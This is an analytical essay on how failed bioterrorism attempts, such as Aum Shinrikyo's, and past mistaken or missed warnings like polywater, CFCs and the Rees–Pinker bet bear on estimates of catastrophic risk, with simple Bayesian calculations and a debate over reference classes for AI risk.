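Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, who renamed himself Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help avert. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by the terrorism researcher Philipp Bleek, reports that Asahara later taught that the apocalypse was inevitable and only the cult would survive it, and finally that the cult should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars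 and won hardly any votes. By then members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who opposed them, and the lawyer's wife and baby.

Few terrorist groups have had resources like Aum Shinrikyo's. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, put its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000, and one leader valued the cult at about 1.5 billion dollars in March 1995. It sold computers, ran restaurants and recruited young scientists and engineers. The head of its biological program had done doctoral work on viruses. The leaders also liked science fiction. They bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons, and several members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for information on earthquake machines.

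In 1990 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult brewed what they took to be botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. They made 450 tons of liquid, by a later estimate. It didn't harm the mice they tried it on, and a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. They sprayed it from trucks anyway, near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and apparently nobody outside the cult noticed. After police arrested three leaders that autumn over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

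The cult started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in the summer of 1993 members sprayed bacteria from the roof of their building in a residential part of Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records 118 complaints about the smell in one day. The cult refused to let officials inspect the building, and from outside the officials could find no obvious danger to health. Police took a sample, which contained a harmless strain, but nobody tested it until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway two years later. Asahara also led a party of doctors and nurses to Zaire, hoping to bring back Ebola virus. None of this work is known to have injured anyone.

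The cult was developing chemical weapons at the same time, and some worked. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who seemed likely to rule against the cult in a property dispute. Seven people died. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo, killing 12 people and injuring nearly 3,800 by Olson's count. Later reports give 13 deaths and more injuries. Olson says the cult knew that police were about to raid it and wanted to kill as many officers as possible.

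### Sorting the causes

Much of what outsiders know about the biological program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Their findings, together with Bleek's and Olson's, suggest several causes of failure, only some of which better technology would remove.

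| Cause | What happened | Would a better method remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The cult probably never had a harmful agent | Yes |
| Skill | The chief biologist had trained on viruses but worked with bacteria, and other organisms contaminated the cultures | Partly, if machines or software supplied the skill |
| Delivery | Sprayers malfunctioned, and trucks missed their targets | Only if the method covered delivery too |
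| Management | Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and the cult used material that had failed its own test | No |
| Police | Arrests for another crime led the cult to shut its facilities | No, though a quicker method would give police less time |
| Conscience | In March 1995 a member chose to leave the toxin out of sprayers meant for a subway station | No |

The last two causes had little to do with biology. The arresting officers did not know that the cult was building weapons facilities on the land. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch, quotes the study's description of Japanese law enforcement as "remarkably lax". Even so, occasional police action made the cult's leaders so nervous that they suspended their programs several times.

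### Deep barriers or repeated bungling?

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asked why the program failed despite the cult's impressive resources and dedicated personnel. An obvious answer is that the task was very hard. Bleek calls the failure "over determined" because the cult would have faced more obstacles if it had overcome the ones that stopped it. Even if members had obtained a harmful agent, they would probably have struggled to produce it in quantity. If they had managed that, they would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and their crude equipment would have harmed few other people. Asahara, the cult's leader, decided that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

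The sarin attacks also support this reading. The same leaders, with the same money and bad habits, succeeded with chemistry, so bad management can't be the whole reason they failed with biology. Danzig said at the launch that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. This agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings on tacit knowledge in state programs.

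But Bleek also thinks the cult struggled as much because of its own bungling as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be less inept. He thinks failed attacks may foreshadow more successful ones. Danzig was struck that the cult "kept coming back to this", and compared the danger to Russian roulette, with one strange cult after another pursuing a useless idea until one of the chambers turns out to be loaded. Fox News quotes the study as saying that terrorists need time, which they will use for trial and error.

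There is better evidence that Aum persisted than that it learned. In 1990 it sprayed a liquid that its own test had shown to be harmless, and in 1993 it returned to mass production without checking that its bacteria were dangerous. It did change its equipment after failed releases, and it moved its main effort to sarin. But a group that keeps repeating its central mistake may get no closer to success with more attempts. The main reason for worry is that a more self-critical group could have used those years better.

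*Why COVID probably hasn't helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) presents two readings of the cult's failure. Pessimists can say that a few missteps prevented something horrific, and optimists can say that the cult failed despite all its advantages. The disagreement is factual and concerns how many obstacles would have remained if the cult had obtained a harmful agent.

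Analysts across the field are divided in a similar way. In *Historical Precedence and Technical Requirements of Biological Weapons Use*, Frerichs, Salerno and colleagues (2004) found that analysts who relied on history usually judged bioterrorism unlikely and limited in its effects, while those who relied on the technology tended to see a growing danger. Frerichs and colleagues used both kinds of evidence and concluded that the probability of a very damaging attack was low but increasing.

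### A calculation with two steps

In a simple model of how past failures bear on a new technology, an attempt has to pass two steps. In the method step, people have to get a procedure to work well enough to produce something harmful. In the delivery step, they have to stay organized, avoid the police and get the product to its victims. If *p* is the chance of passing the method step and *q* is the chance of then passing the delivery step, the chance of success is *pq*.

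Suppose that ten attempts have failed, and that we began with uniform priors, which means that we considered every value of *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Laplace's rule then applies to each step separately. If *n* attempts have reached a step and *s* of them have passed it, the chance that the next one will pass is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

If all ten attempts failed at the method step, our estimate of *p*, the chance of passing that step, is 1/12. No attempt has reached the delivery step, so our estimate of *q*, the chance of passing it, is still the 1/2 we started with. The next attempt therefore has a 1/24 chance of success. If a new technology then lets everyone pass the method step, *p* becomes 1 and the chance of success rises to 1/2.

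If instead five attempts passed the method step and failed at delivery, our estimate of *p* is 6/12 and our estimate of *q* is 1/7. The next attempt has a 1/14 chance of success, and the new technology raises it to 1/7, or about 14 percent.

If we know that ten attempts failed but not where each one failed, we have to average over all the values of *p* and *q* that could have produced ten failures. This gives an attempt about a 6 percent chance of success before the new technology and 30 percent after it.

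| Where the ten attempts failed | Chance that the next one succeeds | Chance once everyone passes the method step |
|---|---|---|
| All at the method step | 4% | 50% |
| Five at each step | 7% | 14% |
| Unknown | 6% | 30% |

The history with the lowest risk today has the highest risk after the discovery, so someone who looked only at the middle column would worry least about the case that a new method could change most.

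The 50 percent figure reflects complete ignorance about delivery, not a measured danger, and it would be the same if nobody had ever attempted anything. Splitting the delivery step into organization and transport, with a uniform prior on each, would lower it to 25 percent without any new evidence. Someone who had good reasons to expect only one attempt in ten to pass the delivery step would still say 10 percent after ten failures at the method step. Five failures at delivery would lower their estimate to about 7 percent, if their prior had a similar shape to the one behind Laplace's rule. So ten failures at the method step give no evidence about delivery either way, and *q* has to be estimated from other data.

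Aum's biological attempts mostly belong in the first row. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both the toxin and the anthrax failures is that the cult never had a dangerous agent. But even a harmless release can show something about delivery, and the cult's sprayers and aim were evidently poor. Its sarin attacks, however, show that it could plan and carry out a deadly attack once it had a weapon.

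The calculation also wrongly treats Aum's releases as independent trials. Spraying a harmless batch of liquid at six targets is one failure at the method step, not six. Counting Aum as two failed programs rather than ten failed releases would raise the estimate of *p* from 1 in 12 to 1 in 4.

### Few attempts, and some that nobody noticed

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks and attempted attacks between 1970 and 2019. *Implications of COVID-19 for Bioterrorism* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022) reports that only 38 of them involved biological weapons. Another database listed 107 biological incidents by 2017, but it also counts plots and attempts to acquire an agent. When police stop a plot before laboratory work starts, its failure is evidence about policing but hardly any evidence about how difficult the work would have been.

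Attempts comparable to Aum's are much rarer. Bleek knew of only one other effort outside governments to make an agent and spread it through the air, the anthrax letters mailed to American politicians and news organizations in 2001. They killed five people and injured 17. According to bpb's *Corona and Bioterrorism*, the FBI concluded that the sender was a senior microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, who already had the skill and access that Aum lacked. If the FBI was right, the letters are the closest thing to a test of what happens when an attacker already has the methods. But this is only one case, and someone who sends letters is probably not trying to kill thousands.

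An earlier attack succeeded because its aim was modest. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in ten restaurants in an Oregon town, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) reports that 751 people fell ill and none died. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the attack as an attempt to incapacitate people briefly with a germ of little military use. The attack therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a group could cause a catastrophe, although it does show that a small group can keep a plan like this one secret.

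Investigators at first blamed the Oregon outbreak on poor food handling and learned that it was deliberate only when members of the group confessed. Aum's toxin releases also went unnoticed at the time, and Olson thinks some may have caused illness that doctors attributed to something else. Other attempts may therefore remain undiscovered.

Nobody could have overlooked a catastrophe, so any hidden attempts either failed or did limited damage. If there were a hundred attempts rather than the ten we know of, each was less likely to succeed than we thought, and our estimate of the yearly risk under the old conditions stays about the same. But ten times as many people would have been willing to try. If a new method gave each of them a fair chance of success, we should expect ten times as many catastrophes as the known attempts suggest.

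### Motive, deterrence and learning

Most terrorists have little use for a weapon that spreads by itself. Ackerman and colleagues point out that such a weapon could harm a group's own supporters and turn them against the group. Groups that want the world to end don't have this reason for restraint. In the 1970s a small group in Chicago called RISE planned to wipe out humanity and repopulate the earth with enlightened people. Its members, who were largely self-taught in microbiology, obtained several kinds of dangerous bacteria before police arrested the two leaders.

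People may decline to try because they expect to fail, and not only because they lack a motive. If motive were the only reason, a new method would not change the number of attempts. *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (Danzig, 2009) describes terrorists as risk-averse and imitative. They prefer explosives, which they know will work, but they copied aircraft hijackings and the kidnapping of diplomats after the first dramatic successes. An easier method could therefore increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. If it doubled the number of attempts and made success five times as likely, the risk would be ten times as high.

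Fear of punishment may hold some people back too, but Danzig doubts it is a strong deterrent, because it is hard to prove who carried out a biological attack. Investigators took seven years to attribute the anthrax letters. New methods could weaken deterrence if they left fewer traces, or strengthen it if they gave investigators better tools.

Learning between attempts is a more serious problem for the calculation, because Laplace's rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a group starts with a 1 percent chance of success and learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point. It has about a 57 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. A group that learns nothing and always has a 5.5 percent chance of success is about as likely to do the same. We couldn't use the ten failures to tell the two groups apart, but on the eleventh attempt the group that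 learns has an 11 percent chance of success, twice that of the other group.

Some attackers do improve with experience. Danzig mentions the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who made 16 attacks over 18 years with steadily better bombs. But a group's experience is often lost when the group ends. Police arrested more than 200 key members of Aum in the weeks after the subway attack, and anyone who took up the same project later would have had to develop most of the practical skill themselves. Repeated failures by one group that learns are therefore more worrying than the same number of failures spread across groups that have no contact with each other.

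### Near misses

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. It finds that people who see such an event as a disaster that didn't happen tend to underestimate the danger afterwards, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to protect themselves. An earlier paper, *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), describes the same tendency to underestimate danger in people whom a hurricane spared by luck.

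These experiments show how people react, but how they should react depends on what prevented the disaster. For example, a system might have run for fifty years without a disaster. In any year there may be an alarm, meaning a dangerous event that becomes a disaster unless a safeguard stops it. We start with uniform priors for the yearly chance of an alarm and for the chance that the safeguard fails.

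If there has been no alarm in fifty years, the chance of one next year is 1/52 by Laplace's rule, and the chance that the untested safeguard fails is 1/2, so the yearly risk is about 1 percent. If there were alarms in ten of the fifty years and the safeguard stopped them all, the chance of an alarm is 11/52 and the chance of failure is 1/12, so the yearly risk is about 1.8 percent. The ten near misses are good evidence that the safeguard works, but they are also evidence that people need it far more often than a record without alarms would suggest. With these priors, the second effect is larger, though even an alarm in every one of the fifty years would raise the estimate only to 1.9 percent.

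The safeguard's past successes are a guide to present risk only if it will work the same way next time. If inspectors found that it had decayed and now had an even chance of failing, the yearly risk would be about 11 percent, despite the ten successes. Investigating why the alarms ended safely can therefore change the estimate much more than listing more alarms.

Aum's biological attacks were probably not near misses. The liquid the cult sprayed at the parliament was harmless. That attack came close to disaster only if the cult could easily have had a dangerous agent instead, and if its equipment would then have worked. Bleek's list of remaining obstacles suggests that it wasn't very close.

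The authorities' safeguards also did poorly. In Tokyo in 1993, neighbors complained, officials visited the building and police collected a sample, but nobody discovered what the cult was doing, and it killed people with sarin the next year. The arrests of 1990 did interrupt the program, but only because the cult misunderstood them. The sprayers of March 1995 were empty because of one member's decision, which no government could have planned for. The arrests of the RISE leaders are better evidence that safeguards can work, since police caught them before they had harmed anyone.

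### What an assessor needs to know

An assessor needs to know how far a failed attempt got, and what evidence shows this, before treating the failure as reassuring. A laboratory test of the material, like the one on the Tokyo sample, is better evidence than the attackers' own account. Aum's leaders, for example, had often misled even Asahara about their progress. The assessor also needs to know what the attackers were trying to achieve and how many of their attempts were separate trials rather than repeated uses of the same bad batch.

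The assessor should next establish whether the cause of the failure still exists. If a group lacked a harmful agent, the assessor should check whether a similar group could get one now. If its leaders deceived one another, new laboratory equipment won't have changed that, but a method needing only one or two people might avoid the problem. If police stopped the group, it matters whether they were looking for weapons or came across the group by chance. For the steps the group never reached, the assessor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as trials with harmless substitutes.

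Information about failed attempts is often missing because they attract less attention than successful ones. Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum's chemical weapons, which had killed people. According to Bleek, apparently nobody questioned the leading members in detail about the biological program until Danzig's team did, years after the attacks.

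## What mistaken warnings and missed dangers show

People easily forget failed attacks but remember failed predictions of disaster well, and some conclude that present warnings are probably mistaken too. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that events keep refuting "tech prophecy", his name for dark warnings about new technology. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's graduate class not to work on speech recognition, because the only use he could imagine for it was government surveillance.

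### Why most warnings might be wrong

The argument needs more than a list of errors, and Pinker gives reasons to expect more warnings than real dangers. People tend to see pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, so a writer can gain from warning of a danger whether or not it exists. He also thinks people who predict disaster underestimate laws, norms and open debate, which help a society turn technology to its own purposes. Critics of Ord's *The Precipice* add that people have long predicted the end of the world, with a poor record, so anyone who predicts it again needs unusually good evidence.

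A poor record of past warnings can justify doubting each new one without justifying inaction. Suppose people have issued a hundred comparable warnings and none has come true. Laplace's rule then gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, so it would be a mistake to believe it just because an eminent scientist made it. But a chance of about 1 percent is still large if the feared event is as bad as Bostrom's devastation. That means at least 1.2 billion deaths, so the expected toll would be about 12 million.

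The hundred warnings are imaginary. Real ones are harder to count, because it is often unclear whether they were false.

### Polywater

In the 1960s Soviet chemists condensed water vapor in hair-thin glass tubes and found a thick liquid that froze at about −40 degrees and boiled at around 200 degrees Celsius. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) recounts that Boris Deryagin, who took over the work, came to believe the liquid was the most stable form of water. In June 1969 a team led by the American chemist Ellis Lippincott reported that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. They suggested that its molecules had linked in a honeycomb pattern, and called it polywater.

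That October the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in the journal *Nature* that polywater might be the most dangerous material on earth. If it was more stable than ordinary water, a speck of it might convert any water it touched, much like the fictional ice-nine. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* quotes him as saying that once particles of it had spread through the soil, "it will be too late to do anything." He wanted scientists to treat polywater like a deadly virus until they established that it was safe.

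Doubters replied that if polywater were the most stable form of water, all the water in contact with it should already have changed. Stability alone doesn't prove this, because a more stable form doesn't always take over quickly. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds don't readily turn into graphite. Polywater could therefore have existed and been harmless. To pose a new threat to the oceans, it had to spread quickly and be absent from nature. But Time reported that it collected in the tubes within two or three days, and water vapor meets quartz in damp sand all over the world. If polywater formed that easily and spread, the oceans would have turned into it long ago.

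Chemists settled the matter by analyzing the liquid. Bascom, Brooks and Worthington (1970), in *Evidence that Polywater is a Colloidal Silicate Sol*, identified it as fine silicate particles suspended in water. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found sodium, potassium and chloride in his samples, and showed that sweat wrung from his T-shirt after a handball game had the same spectrum as polywater. By 1973, Physics Today reported, Deryagin had found silicon or other contaminants in even his cleanest samples and accepted that impurities explained all of the liquid's unusual properties.

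Polywater posed no danger because it did not exist, but Donahoe was not clearly wrong to speak up. He relied on a leading expert's paper in *Science* that said it existed, and he asked for care only until someone had tested it. Laboratories had so little of the liquid that handling it carefully would have taken almost no effort. His case is a good reason to distrust warnings that depend on a new and unexplained result, but many don't. The physicists who feared a nuclear bomb in 1939, for example, already had several independent measurements of fission.

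### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually put the combined DNA into bacteria, often a species that lives in the human gut. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumors might escape and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments.

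The following year, leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California. Rees (2021) recalls in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that they agreed on guidelines about which experiments nobody should do. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them in later years as biologists gained experience.

The warning was mostly a false alarm for routine experiments, which biologists have since done on an enormous scale under looser rules without causing an epidemic. The absence of an epidemic is much weaker evidence about the experiments that the guidelines discouraged, because few people did them. The precautions may have prevented a disaster in those cases, or there may have been none to prevent.

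It is also hard to say when the test ended. In 2011 two research groups made the H5N1 influenza virus spread more easily between mammals. Rees says they also made it more virulent, though none of the ferrets that caught the Dutch group's virus through the air died. In 2018 a Canadian team reported building an extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could build smallpox too. The people who worried in 1974 did not predict these experiments, but their fear that genetic techniques would let laboratories create dangerous organisms no longer looks foolish.

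### A bet on a biological disaster

Martin Rees, the astronomer who gave civilization an even chance of surviving the century, predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity.

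The writer Bob Ostertag quotes the detailed terms. They used the highest of several health agencies' counts and excluded indirect deaths and natural pandemics. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died.

Covid-19 easily passed the bet's threshold, causing 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. The outcome then depended only on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favored an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed that the evidence was too weak and put off the decision.

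In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that they borrowed this test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus resolved the question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

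By then, however, Pinker thought it somewhat more likely than not that he deserved to lose. He told Ridley he was still uncertain but put the chance of a leak at 0.6, and he wrote that winning the bet did not settle the scientific question. Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak.

The "No" is very weak evidence about the virus, because it mainly reflects whether health agencies were willing to make such a statement. Ridley, who favors the leak explanation, expected nearly all of them to stay silent whatever had happened. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that two agencies would report a leak in time if one had occurred, and no chance if it hadn't. Someone who initially put the probability of a leak at 60 percent should then lower it only to 59 percent.

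Later investigations have not settled it either. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA leaned toward a laboratory origin with low confidence and still considered both explanations plausible. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group said most of the scientific data supported an animal origin. But according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025), the group never obtained the data it needed to evaluate a laboratory accident. In Nature's *COVID’s origins* (2026), 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated that there can be no certainty until more information appears. Rees's prediction therefore remains undecided.

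Even proof of a leak would only partly vindicate him. He had expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and he worried about lone eccentrics. An accident at a major virology institute would have met the wording of the bet, but it would not have shown that so many people could cause a disaster.

### Refrigerators and lithium

A count of warnings leaves out the dangers that nobody warned about in time. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a well-known example. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) includes them among several harmful inventions whose makers meant to help people. Industry adopted CFCs from around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor toxic, a large improvement on the gases then in use.

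CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Because the reactions leave the chlorine atom intact, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974, when CFCs had been in use for more than forty years. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut production.

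The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said things could have gone much worse if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought ozone holes would have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky. This claim of luck is better founded than Bostrom's about the urn because chemists can measure what bromine does to ozone, though it is harder to say how close industry came to choosing bromine.

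The 1974 warning about CFCs was correct, and people acted on it before the damage became far worse. This case also counts against the view that warnings are usually wrong.

The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb missed a danger of another kind. They expected it to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The bomb needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and produced it during the explosion when neutrons split lithium-6. The designers had expected the lithium-7 in the fuel to do nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, producing more tritium, which fed more fusion. Nielsen compares the extra 9 megatons to about 600 Hiroshima bombs and writes that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radiation.

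Castle Bravo's designers knew the test was dangerous but underestimated how dangerous. They learned of their mistake within moments, whereas CFCs did damage for decades before anyone suspected them. Both cases show that capable experts can overlook a reaction that matters. Because neither ended civilization, they are not evidence that an overlooked reaction could easily do so.

### Keeping score

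It is tempting to set the missed dangers against the false alarms and call it a draw. But they answer different questions. False alarms bear on how often a warning is right, and missed dangers on how often a real danger comes with a warning. Both rates can be low at once. Imagine a thousand new technologies, ten of them dangerous:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Experts warned | 2 | 48 |
| Nobody warned | 8 | 942 |

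In this example, 96 percent of the warnings are false, as Pinker would expect, and 80 percent of the dangers come without a warning, as Nielsen might fear. Still, people who ignored every warning because most are false would lose their best clue to which technologies are dangerous. A technology that experts have warned about has a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with about 0.8 percent for the others.

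The real numbers for such a table are unknown, and lists of famous errors can't supply them. Pinker's reminders of failed prophecy include "1984" and "2001", which are a novel and a film rather than forecasts. The introduction to his essay lists the population bomb, the Y2K computer bug and a plague of tiny self-copying machines. Someone on the other side can answer with Rutherford's "moonshine" and Leahy's confidence that the atomic bomb would never go off. Both sides choose their cases after learning how they ended. To estimate a rate, a historian would have to fix the selection in advance, for example by taking every warning about a new technology that one journal published in the 1970s and then finding out what happened.

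The historian would also need to know what people did about each warning. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, so the small number of serious failures that New Year does not prove that the Y2K warnings were baseless. But countries that did much less repair work also had few serious failures, so the repairs may not have prevented much. The polywater warning is easier to judge, because polywater would have been harmless whatever anyone did.

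Pinker's faith in institutions makes this problem worse for his argument. If open societies are good at adapting to dangers, some warnings will not come true because people acted on them. Counting those warnings as false, and dismissing later ones on that basis, would weaken the process that Pinker relies on.

Predictions of human extinction are also subject to an observation selection effect, because survivors can only find failed ones. If Thomas is right about survival, the record of failed predictions still counts against people who claimed that doom was certain, because humanity might not have been here to read it. But it is weak evidence against claims of a smaller risk. If twenty independent dangers each had a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, there would be a 54 percent chance that none did.

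Smaller disasters are more informative, since plenty of people would have lived to record them. If past warnings had generally been right about the dangers but overstated their extent, we would expect many cases in which a new technology killed millions without killing everyone. There have been few such cases, which is better evidence for Pinker's side than the failure of doomsday predictions. This evidence is weaker for pandemics and wars than for most other harms, because Pinker and Rees agree that the sizes of pandemics and wars have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme events are rare but not vanishingly so, and one event can do more damage than all the earlier ones together.

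### Which past cases count?

Anyone applying a base rate has to decide which past cases resemble the new one. Forecasters call these cases a *reference class*. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and the exact choice of drivers changes the estimate only modestly. But an unprecedented technology may fit several reference classes that give very different estimates.

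The danger from mirror bacteria looks small when they are compared with the organisms biologists have engineered since the 1970s, nearly all of which have been harmless, but enormous when they are compared with diseases that reach a population without immunity. In parts of Mesoamerica, epidemics and conquest killed up to 90 percent of the people in the sixteenth century. Both comparisons are relevant, and counting more cases of either kind would not tell us which is closer. Experiments on how immune cells respond to mirror molecules might, because they test the mechanism that could make the bacteria dangerous.

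The fullest dispute about reference classes concerns artificial intelligence. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070 at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. He takes this as a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation, but adds that most of the classes don't support a chance of doom above one half.

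Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, draw the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. They accept that no reference class is perfect but think AI is too far from every precedent for any to yield a usable number. A good theory could replace precedents. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory predicts how a technology will develop and how people will govern it. That leaves only personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

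Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can't justify such estimates. If one forecaster always knew the true probability and another was equally good but never went below 1 percent, the second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand, yet their scores on ordinary questions would be almost identical. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart, assuming they answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 should be enough, but nobody has a record that long either. This is a serious problem for anyone who trusts the tournament forecasts of extinction because superforecasters made them.

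Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on these probabilities, particularly when a policy would restrict what people may do. They are right that a probability shouldn't be trusted without an explanation. But governments still have to decide whether to allow particular kinds of research, and they can't do that sensibly without some view of how likely a disaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. Monitoring for new diseases is such a policy, but a ban on building mirror bacteria is not, because it would bring no benefit if the bacteria were harmless.

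In such a case, an official can work out how high the risk would have to be to justify a ban. Suppose a ban would cause 10,000 deaths through lost medicines, and the disaster it guards against would kill a billion people. If the ban would reliably prevent the disaster, it saves lives on average whenever the chance of disaster without it is above 1 in 100,000. An official who thought the true chance was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 could support the ban without choosing a figure. If the plausible range ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, it would include the threshold, and the official would need better evidence about the danger itself, which averaging more guesses would not provide.
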